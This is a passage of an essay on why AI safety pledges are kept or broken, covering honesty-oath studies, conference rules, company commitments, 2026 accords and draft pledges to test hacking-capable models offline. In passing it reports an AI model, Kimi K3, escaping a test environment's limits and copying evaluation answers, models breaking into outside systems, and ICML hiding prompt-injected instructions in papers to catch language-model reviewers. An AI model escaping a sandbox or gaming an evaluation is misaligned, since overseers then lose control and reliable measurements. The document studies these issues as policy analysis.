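Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested promises directly in a much larger trial, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for real money, in which players could keep more by cheating. Each participant took either no oath or one of 21 honesty oaths that a panel of 44 researchers had proposed and selected. Each group had nearly 1,000 people.

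Ten of the 21 oaths clearly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 produced no clear improvement.

The experiment on the ACM code could easily have missed effects like these. Reliably detecting a fall in cheating from 20% to 12% takes more than 300 people in each group, far more than McNamara and colleagues had in total.

All 21 oaths asked for honesty, so the wording evidently made a difference. But the oaths differed in several ways at once, so their ranking doesn't clearly show whether specific oaths work better than vague ones. Experts predicted the results better than laypeople did, but neither group identified the most effective oaths. Drafters who want a pledge to be kept, not just signed, should probably test several versions before choosing one.

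The participants chose minutes after taking the oath, with small sums at stake. A researcher who promises to test dangerous models only offline has to remember the promise for years, including when keeping it would delay a paper.

A retracted study of signatures is another reason for caution. In 2012 a well-known paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, and some public agencies took up the idea. Its authors failed to replicate the result in 2020. The next year the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in one of the experiments, and the journal retracted the paper. Zickfeld and colleagues used a far bigger sample, but a safety regime should not depend on the psychological effect of signing.

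### A promise that researchers already make

Many scientists write in their papers that they will share their data with anyone who asks. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published declaration of data sharing*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers containing that offer and received it for 122 of them, or 6.8%.

Some authors may have missed the email, and others may have had legitimate worries about patients' privacy. Still, these researchers had individually bound themselves in print, under their own names, and hardly any did what they had promised. By the time someone asked for the files, the journal had already published the paper, so the authors had nothing to gain from finding and cleaning them.

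This is the most discouraging evidence for a pledge by AI researchers, because the people and the setting are so similar to their own. By contrast, geneticists under the Bermuda Principles shared their data without waiting for a request, and their funders monitored them.

### Rules at the conference door

Researchers badly want to publish, so conferences and journals can influence what they do. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that the investigators hadn't entered in a public register. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials in the main American register rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Researchers had been able to register trials for years, but many did so only when journals required it.

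In 2020 NeurIPS tried a less strict rule, which required authors to add a broader impact statement covering the ethical aspects of their work and its possible effects on society, good and bad. The organisers told authors that reviewers wouldn't reject a paper solely because of this statement, and that people doing theoretical work could simply write that they foresaw no consequences.

Most authors wrote a statement. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300. The statements discussed privacy and bias, but also the efficiency and robustness of the authors' methods, which the papers would have promoted elsewhere anyway. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that authors were more willing to discuss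 benefits than harms. Ashurst's group attributed this to weak incentives and unclear guidance. The requirement could make research safer only by leading authors to change or drop projects, and neither group could tell whether it had done so.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist. Authors now answer questions on topics such as reproducibility, societal impact and safeguards for models that people could misuse, and briefly justify each answer. The organisers reject papers without a checklist before review. Authors can answer "no" if they explain why, so this rule ensures only that they complete the checklist, and reviewers have to judge the answers.

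NeurIPS has also adopted a code of ethics that applies to everyone who submits. It covers the treatment of research participants and data, the possible harms of the work, and ways to reduce them. Much of it lists things for authors to consider, but it also bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This ban overlaps with the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, but it applies to authors who never signed the pledge, and a programme committee can enforce it. Reviewers can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers, and in serious cases the organisers can reject it.

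A researcher can post a rejected paper online the same day. Rejection penalizes people who need publications to get a job, but it may matter little to a company engineer with a finished product.

In 2026 ICML, another large machine learning conference, caught some reviewers using language models to write their reviews only a few months after they had explicitly agreed not to. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a language model insert telltale phrases into a review. They found those phrases in the reviews of about 500 people who had made the agreement, and rejected those reviewers' own papers. The case shows that a conference can detect and punish a breach if its organisers are willing to design a test.

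### What companies did with their promises

Company pledges are better documented than researchers' pledges, because journalists and academics track them. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined that September. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting what their models could and couldn't do.

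The companies also promised less than people tend to remember. As *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains, the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. A company whose best model lagged behind the leaders' could release it without the commitments applying. In September the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced existing model.

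The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. By then Apple had joined, bringing the total to 16 companies. The average score was just over half, although OpenAI reached 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that a company hadn't shown the public that it kept the commitment. The company may still protect its model weights very well, since it has good commercial reasons to do so and could weaken its security by describing how. The scores therefore measure disclosure more than conduct. This is a problem with the commitment as well as the rubric, because other people have little reason to rely on a promise that only the company can check.

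At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Their deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies, later joined by four others, also agreed to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold.

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. That is a fairly good record for a voluntary pledge, and the deadline seems to have helped, since several companies published theirs in the last weeks before the summit. It is much harder to say whether the companies would keep their promise not to build a dangerous model, because each one sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

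Even the promise to be open led to a dispute. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March, weeks before it published details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Both sides could argue their case because the signatories hadn't specified what a company must publish by release day, or whether an "experimental" release counts.

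Putting a number in a pledge doesn't guarantee compliance either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. The signatories at Ditchley Park wanted developers to spend a third of their budgets on safety, and this case suggests that an outside auditor would have to see the accounts to confirm that they did.

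### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise of any leading company. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it would stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time.

At first, the policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give significant help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so it applied the stricter security and misuse controls its policy specified for such a model. This cost money and annoyed some users, but the model still went on sale.

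In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Under the new version, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. It replaced the pledge with published safety plans and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

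Kaplan's argument is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. If a careful developer stops and three careless ones continue, the public may be no safer, and the careful developer loses whatever influence it had. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The main change since then was how much Anthropic would have to give up to keep it. People who relied on the pledge learned that Anthropic could withdraw it by revising its own document, without asking them.

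Competition is a better excuse for abandoning some commitments than others. Anthropic could keep the stricter controls on Claude Opus 4 and still compete while rivals carried on, but it couldn't halt development and still compete. This matches the worries of employees who want governments to slow every company down together, and it gives reason to doubt any moratorium that each signatory can leave on its own.

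### Three texts from late 2026

Governments and companies announced three more agreements after the summer's break-ins. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord of September and the Paris call for AI safety and security of November. Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris call. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In December a British charity published the Dumfries House Principles, which several of the same companies helped draft.

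| | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Six companies | Governments, developers and "researchers" | Everyone who builds, uses or governs AI |
| What is the clearest act? | Hire an outside auditor | Build a way to shut down models they control | Leave decisions to kill or convict to people |
| When does it apply? | From dates agreed two months later | No dates | No dates |
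| How does anyone check? | Outsiders can see whether a company has an auditor, but not what the auditor tests | Outsiders can read disclosures, but can't easily test a shutdown mechanism | No reporting |
| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

In the White House accord, the six companies mainly promised to set up internal controls and have outsiders assess them. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", plainly a response to the break-ins. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

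President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. The companies also did not specify who the auditors would be or what they would have to test. An auditor with a narrow brief could truthfully report that every control worked as intended, even if the controls were poor.

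The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. A journalist can at least ask each company in January to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative.

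The French government announced the **Paris call**, a joint text, on 9 November. Early reports counted seven companies. On the first day, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed ten, along with six governments and four research and advocacy groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. A day later, the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but did not list the Japanese company Sakana AI. In the Canadian copy, the parties want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch copy adds verification.

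That one word doesn't oblige anyone to verify anything, but some of the other verbs matter. The developers used a different verb for each level of obligation:

- They *commit* to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training.
- They *commit* to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements.
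- They *acknowledge* the danger that people will strip the safeguards out of models.
- They *recognize* the importance of monitoring, internal testing and reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

The shutdown mechanism is the most valuable of these. A company that has built one can stop a model that starts attacking outside systems, including models the public has never seen, like those that broke into Hugging Face. But the developers didn't say when they would use it. The promise on evaluation is so qualified that a company could keep it by carrying on as before.

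Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, which helped organise the 2025 red lines call, complained that the text is too weak. Neither the United States nor China signed, and BetaKit questions how effective the commitments can be without them.

Unusually for a text of this kind, the Paris call also names researchers as a party. "Policy makers, researchers and developers" commit to a common framework for evaluating models and to sharing information about incidents. But the listed signatories are governments, companies and, on the first day, four organisations. No university signed, and the heads of nine governments can't commit university researchers to report incidents. AI researchers who want to take up these commitments will have to write and sign a text of their own.

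**The Dumfries House Principles.** In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that arranges private discussions of international affairs, then ran confidential talks that led to ten principles, published on 4 December. Among these are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that "technical power confers no right to govern", and that decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty should remain with people.

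It isn't entirely clear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) also relies on the BBC for the companies' agreement, but reports that none of them formally signed and that royal sources treated their help with the drafting and their attendance at the launch as signs of support. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes people from these companies as contributors and lists no signatories, which fits Freedom Bunker's account better.

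Signing the principles would have changed little, because they are mostly about values and aren't meant as a system of regulation. Their clearest rule concerns decisions made by armies, courts and hospitals, so an AI company could follow it without changing how it trains models. Red lines on bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems would need an international agreement, which the principles call for but don't provide. The principles may have been useful as an attempt to bring together people who disagree, and the king mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

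### What the kept promises had in common

Medical researchers registered their trials, NeurIPS authors filled in the checklist, and most of the Seoul signatories published a framework. Each of these was a single task with a due date, and an outsider could check in a few minutes whether the person or company had done it. A commitment to publish a framework by February is easier to plan for, and harder to put off unnoticed, than a commitment to protect model weights.

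Someone could also withhold something the signatory wanted or criticize them publicly. Medical journals could refuse the paper, and governments could embarrass a company that arrived in Paris with nothing to show, but a scientist who ignored an email about data faced neither consequence.

How much a promise requires people to give up probably matters most to whether they keep it, though this is hard to separate from the other factors. Filling in a form does not put anyone behind their rivals. The promises that failed most clearly would have required OpenAI to give up scarce computing power and Anthropic to pause while rivals moved ahead. The pledge by American physicists to refuse missile-defence money is a partial exception. Some of them did give up funding, but they had plenty of other sources, and no competitor could use the money to put them out of work.

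People may keep easy promises because they were going to do those things anyway. Several companies had published safety frameworks before Seoul, so part of the 60% can't be due to the pledge. Trial registration is much better evidence of a change in behaviour, because registrations jumped when the journals' rule took effect. For most AI pledges, nobody measured what the signatories were doing beforehand. Anyone who organises a commitment among researchers could easily check for a change by asking signatories, before they sign and again a year later, how they test models or report accidents.

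People can also keep a commitment without making research safer. NeurIPS received thousands of impact statements, but many had little substance, and companies can hire auditors who examine very little. Making a commitment easy to check tends to make it more about paperwork. Organisers need to choose an action that outsiders can see and that also makes an accident less likely, such as publishing the network logs of a dangerous test.

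### Do pledges delay laws or prepare them?

Critics of voluntary pledges often say they help companies avoid regulation. A politician who has just appeared with six chief executives can say the problem is being dealt with. The day after the White House accord, Duball took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In 2023, too, the companies had said they intended to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress still hasn't passed such a law.

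Some supporters of the accord expect the same effect and welcome it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that public promises could ease some of the concerns behind calls for more regulation.

The chemical industry shows how pledges can fail. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care and promised to improve their safety and environmental record. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and if anything more slowly. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company could enjoy the reputation of a member without making the improvements it had promised.

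One defense of pledges is that they give legislators something to copy. The six companies wrote in the accord that it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time. California has already done this with an earlier promise. A law signed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents. These requirements are close to what companies had promised in Seoul, but the law adds fines. Because many companies were already meeting the requirements, it was much harder for them to call the rules unworkable.

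A public promise can also have some legal force without a new law. The Cato Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a company for breaking one. Precise promises are easier to enforce. The FTC could show that a company never hired the auditor it had promised, but it would struggle to show that the company's controls weren't "robust". The risk of punishment also gives company lawyers a reason to ask for vague wording or no promise at all.

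We can't know whether the White House commitments delayed legislation over the past three years, and Congress rarely passes technology laws quickly anyway. On balance, though, vague pledges do seem to cause delay, because they let politicians claim progress and contain nothing that a legislator could use. The Seoul commitment did better because its signatories had to produce documents that lawmakers could use to see what a reasonable requirement would look like.

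Even a law doesn't guarantee compliance. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results publicly, with large daily fines for those who don't. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials due to report had done so on time. The government hadn't fined anyone. Medical journals had no legal powers, but researchers believed they would reject papers on unregistered trials, and thousands registered their trials within a few months.

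## Forms a shared commitment could take

Researchers who agree that dangerous models belong on disconnected machines still have to decide what form their commitment should take. They could each make a promise, make a promise that takes effect only when others join, or ask a conference to adopt a rule. Each form addresses a different obstacle. Some suit people who want the same rule for different reasons, and others suit people who are willing to sign, but not alone.

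### Agreeing on the act and leaving out the reason

People could sign the containment letter of October 2026 whether they blamed the summer's break-ins on AI systems with the wrong goals or on careless security. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized."

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, developed the idea from legal disputes. Judges with incompatible theories of what the law is for can still agree on who should win a case. They then explain only as much as the case needs. If they get stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more particular one.

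People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about what it means in practice. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives phrases like "freedom of speech" as examples, and thinks people couldn't write constitutions without such agreements. Most AI principles resemble these phrases. A safety commitment has to be more like the judges' agreement, where the parties settle what will happen.

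The standard example of agreeing on commitments without agreeing on the reasons for them is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948. In the familiar story, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asked thinkers around the world about the basis of human rights. They agreed on the rights but not on the reasons, and the drafters built on that agreement. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain said that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

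The thinkers UNESCO surveyed had much less to do with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights than the story suggests. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights Back to the Future* (2018) recounts that UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in 1947 and got about 60 replies, not all of them friendly. The British critic Herbert Read answered that until people had done something about human aggression, it was "merely futile to discuss human rights". When UNESCO's report reached the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was responsible for the declaration, most of the members apparently hadn't known about the survey. The commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing the report to members' governments or using it in the drafting. Pallares Yabur's *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (2018) likewise describes Maritain's role in the drafting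 as marginal.

The declaration is still a good example, because the delegates themselves left out the reasons for human rights. A draft of the first article said that human beings are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil's delegation wanted to add that God had created them in his image. The delegates kept neither phrase, so believers and atheists could vote for the same sentence. The whole declaration passed by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The true story is more encouraging than the legend for anyone drafting a commitment on AI, because the delegates didn't need philosophers to agree first.

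In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed this kind of agreement for AI policy. They were writing about the split between people who focus on near-term harms and people who focus on long-term dangers, a split they thought others had exaggerated. They think an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The dispute over catastrophic risk seems intractable, since eight weeks of structured argument between sceptics and worried specialists hardly moved either group. The break-ins are a decent argument for urgency, although Stix and Maas admit that anyone who proposes such an agreement has already taken a side on whether the problem is urgent.

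Stix and Maas suggested several subjects for agreement, including military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. For example, one researcher may worry about criminals using a new language model, while another worries about what open publication will lead to once systems are far more capable. Both can support a norm that authors consider misuse before they publish. Stix and Maas also expect such policies to stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

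Their historical evidence is weaker. They contrast two cases. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced an uncertain field to two caricatures. The scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, and their ideas helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to want that treaty, so it's hard to say how much the scientists' unity contributed.

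### When the disagreement comes back

People who set aside a disagreement to get a text signed may have to settle it when they apply the text. This happened with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which wasn't legally binding. When governments tried to turn it into treaty law, Western countries gave priority to civil and political rights and the Soviet bloc to economic and social ones. The Declaration survived, but governments ended up with two separate treaties, which the General Assembly didn't adopt until 1966. The United States has never ratified the one on economic and social rights.

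Researchers would probably also disagree about when to relax containment. According to InfoCom, the October letter's drafters think that what a connected model may do should depend on how well people can predict its behaviour, including whether its goals might differ from its makers' intentions. Suppose a company builds a much better sandbox (a sealed test environment) and outside testers fail to break out of it. A researcher who blamed the summer's incidents on bad engineering would now be willing to give the model a limited connection, but one who blamed the models' goals would want evidence about the model itself, since it might find a way out that the testers had missed.

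The drafters left this problem to the international standards body they proposed. That is a reasonable way to postpone the argument, but the body doesn't exist, and its members would face the same disagreement.

I think the objection is correct, but drafters can limit the damage because they can usually predict where the disagreement will reappear. It will be wherever someone has to use judgement, mostly in exceptions, end dates and undefined terms. Drafters can name in advance who decides on an exception, for instance a qualified person from outside the project. They can also give the whole text an expiry date, so that signatories must reconsider it when the technology has changed. Stix and Maas worry that incompletely theorized agreements are brittle and work only as stopgaps, but an expiry date at least makes clear when the stopgap ends.

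The reasons behind some commitments hardly affect how people apply them. For example, signatories who promise to publish an account of every escape within 30 days have to do so whatever they think caused the escape.

Stix and Maas also fear that a premature agreement could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. This seems a small risk in AI, where people have argued about the underlying questions for years and still do. Their warning about vagueness is more important. If the parties agree only that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", they have stopped debating principles but still have no policy. Stix and Maas call this outcome "worst-of-both-worlds" and recommend staying close to concrete actions, though a concrete text usually needs more clauses.

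### What each clause costs

Suppose 1,000 researchers read a pledge with five clauses. Each clause is acceptable to 900 of them, and nobody signs a pledge that contains a clause they reject. The number who sign could be anywhere from 500 to 900:

- If the same 100 people object to every clause, the other 900 sign.
- If each clause has its own 100 objectors, 500 people object to something and only 500 sign.
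- If a person's view of one clause tells you nothing about their view of the others, the share who accept all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%, so about 590 sign.

With ten such clauses, the independent figure falls to 35%, and in the worst case nobody signs at all.

The most realistic case depends on whose concerns the clauses address. If all five are about containing dangerous models, mostly the same people will object to each one, and the result will be closer to 90%. But if a text includes one clause about human extinction and another about the pay of data workers, so that each camp has something it likes, the people who reject the first are probably different from those who reject the second, which pushes the result towards 50%. Giving each camp its favourite clause therefore loses more signatories than most other ways of lengthening a text. It can still be worth doing, because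 some people won't sign unless their own concern is included, and the arithmetic covers only the people a clause drives away.

Adding a popular clause to a shared commitment loses far fewer supporters than adding a less popular one. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, seven practices each won agreement from 98% of those who rated them. If the same people had rated all seven, at least 86% would have agreed with the whole set. Promises about the respondents' own work would presumably have won less agreement.

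The arithmetic also assumes that people won't sign if they object to even one clause. That assumption is right for a pledge, although some people signed the 2023 pause letter without agreeing with all of it.

A modular statement avoids the problem by letting people sign each clause separately. In the independent case, each clause would get 900 signatures, and nearly everyone would sign at least one. Governments took this approach in the European Social Charter of 1961, which required each country to accept at least five of seven core articles and a minimum number of provisions overall, but let it choose the rest from a longer list.

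When signatories can leave out clauses, their total number is no longer a good measure of support. An organiser could announce that 1,000 researchers had signed, even if 410 of them had left out at least one clause, quite possibly the most important one. Compliance also becomes harder to check, because an outsider has to look up what each person promised. And if only 40 people accept the clause on outside audits, opponents of audits can cite that number as evidence of weak support.

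Signatories also lose the chance to trade when they can sign clauses separately. Suppose one researcher would accept outside audits in return for a clause protecting data workers, and another would accept that clause in return for audits. Both would sign a text that included the two, but if they can choose, each may sign only the clause they already wanted. A fixed core that everyone has to sign, with a few optional clauses and a published count of signatories for each, would keep some of the benefits of both all-or-nothing and clause-by-clause signing. For containment, I'd put offline testing and reporting of escapes in the core and leave audits optional.

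### Waiting for someone else to sign

Modular texts don't help a researcher who accepts every clause but is afraid to sign alone, because that researcher's decision depends on whether others will sign.

Suppose that signing in company is worth B to a researcher, because critics can't single anyone out and the text has some influence. Signing alone costs C, perhaps in ridicule or an annoyed employer, and not signing is worth nothing either way. If p is the chance of having company, then signing is worth, on average,

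pB − (1 − p)C.

A researcher can expect to gain from signing when p, the chance that others sign too, is greater than C/(B + C), where B is the gain from signing with others and C is the loss from signing alone. If B = 3 and C = 1, the researcher should sign when p is above 1/4. If B = 1 and C = 3, p has to be above 3/4.

The same group of researchers, with the same opinions of the text, can therefore all sign or all decline, depending on whether they expect the others to sign. A short list of signatures may show only that people expected few others to sign, so organisers have good reason to recruit some well-known names before they publish.

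The model fits fear of exposure from signing alone much better than it fits competition. Suppose a company gains 3 if every company holds back, but 5 if it races ahead while the others hold back. It will prefer not to sign even if it is certain that the others will. To change its mind, it would need to face a penalty or know that the deal would collapse without it.

### Thresholds and conditional pledges

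In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a tiny difference between two groups can produce opposite results. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the one with threshold 0 signs a letter first. The one with threshold 1 sees that name and signs, the one with threshold 2 sees two names and signs, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

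If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 signs and nobody follows. A journalist comparing the two letters would probably conclude that one group of researchers was united and the other didn't care, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both groups.

A conditional pledge fixes this. Suppose the organisers collect names privately and promise to publish them only when they have 50. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can sign safely, because their name will appear beside at least 49 others. There are still exactly 50 such people after the change, so the organisers publish the list. The person with threshold 50 then sees 50 names and signs, the person with threshold 51 follows, and the list again reaches 100 without anyone having to be the second public signer.

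In that example, 50 people were willing and the organisers needed all of them, so the list would not have been published if one had been on holiday. Organisers should probably set the required number well below the support they expect. Alternatively, they could ask each person to name their own number, then publish the longest list on which everyone's condition is met. In this group, that list would have all 100 names.

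AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends that the companies make conditional commitments. Some measures burden a company that takes them alone and achieve little unless its rivals take them too. The site argues that a company should promise to take such measures if it gets assurance that all the other frontier companies will, and should explain what would count as assurance. Without that explanation, the company could always claim to be waiting for assurance.

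If a commitment takes effect only once every important party has joined, each of them has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. Researchers who promise to test models offline don't need such a strict condition, because they lose little if a colleague elsewhere refuses.

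Conditional pledges have other weaknesses. Signatories have to trust the organisers to keep their names secret, and a leak would expose the people who feared it most. People can also sign without expecting to have to act, if they think the pledge will never reach the required number of signatures.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that people will keep the promise, either. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 participants were living there. Moving is a lot to ask, though, and some of the signatures were more than ten years old when the project reached its target.

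### Promises that wait for a warning sign

In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to have certain protections in place if its AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. This differs from a conditional pledge, which depends on what other people do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank.

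In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say over 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't manage this shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

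People can sign such a commitment without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the commitment will soon produce real safeguards, while someone who doesn't expect it for decades thinks the commitment will require little more than running some tests.

They do have to agree on the trigger and on how to measure it, which is difficult. The ideal experiment would test whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help, but nobody can responsibly run it. Karnofsky lists substitutes, from laboratory tasks with harmless organisms to simple questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the questions is probably not much use to a terrorist, but it is unclear whether one that does well would be, so the questions become much less useful as models improve.

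Developers can leave a safety margin by acting when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the threshold in an if-then commitment. People who think catastrophe is likely will want a large margin, while those who don't will see it as a way to impose the safeguards on harmless models. If-then commitments were supposed to set aside this disagreement about risk, but it comes back when people decide how large the margin should be.

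Test results can mislead in both directions. A model that seems incapable may succeed with different prompts or better tools, and a model that seems capable may have memorised similar problems. Karnofsky accepts that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has crossed the line.

Hacking ability is easier to measure than help with weapons, because researchers can count how many real software flaws a model turns into working attacks. ExploitGym does this with 898 flaws. However, the attack on Hugging Face shows that running such a test can itself lead to a real attack. Internet access can also make the results invalid. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, got round the limits of a test environment and copied the answers to an evaluation from GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A score obtained that way doesn't measure the model's ability. Anyone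 who uses hacking ability as a trigger should therefore run the test offline, both for safety and to get a valid score.

The wording of the trigger matters too. AI Lab Watch complained that no laboratory had promised to stop deploying a model once it had "demonstrably tried to escape". That wording would have caused disputes in 2026, because LeCun says the agents did what people had asked, so he could deny that they had tried to escape. Researchers could instead check a network log to see whether a model had contacted an outside machine, without having to agree on its intentions.

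Karnofsky also discusses "escape clauses", which would let a company drop its commitment if a rival that isn't following it is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes the commitment easier to sign and lets the company be more honest about competition. But the commitment may then lapse just when a race is most dangerous, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows that this is a real possibility. A commitment to offline testing needs an escape clause much less, because a company can test offline without falling far behind.

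Karnofsky says if-then commitments work poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to notice problems and respond. Biased decisions and the poor treatment of data workers are largely harms of this kind. A text containing only if-then commitments would therefore offer little to researchers who care most about them.

### One proposal in five forms

These forms are easier to compare when applied to the same proposal. The October letter's first recommendation was that organisations should keep "cyber-capable" models off outside networks by default. I wrote the drafts below as illustrations, including their numbers and dates, and they differ from the letter in two ways.

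The drafts mostly avoid the term "cyber-capable", which the letter doesn't define, by applying the duty whenever a researcher tests a model's hacking ability. Researchers know when they are running such a test, even if they don't know how good the model is at hacking. The drafts also exclude deployed products, most of which need a connection.

"Offline" needs a definition as well. Most academics can't run the leading companies' models on their own computers, so they send requests over the internet to the company's servers, and a complete disconnection would end their research. In these drafts, "offline" means that the machine a model is operating can connect to nothing outside the test except the server that runs the model. A capable model might find a way to escape through that connection, but researchers who use open-weight models can close it too.

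A personal pledge could read:

> From 1 March, I will use only offline machines to test AI models' ability to hack. If I need an exception, I will publish my reasons before the test. If a model reaches an outside system during one of my tests, I will publish an account of what happened within 30 days.

Researchers could sign this tomorrow without asking a conference or a government, though company staff would probably need permission to publish. Nobody could easily detect a secret breach. I'd worry most about the reporting clause. Most of the biomedical researchers who had offered in print to share their data didn't send it when asked, and reporting an escape publicly would be far more embarrassing than sharing data.

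A conditional pledge adds a starting condition:

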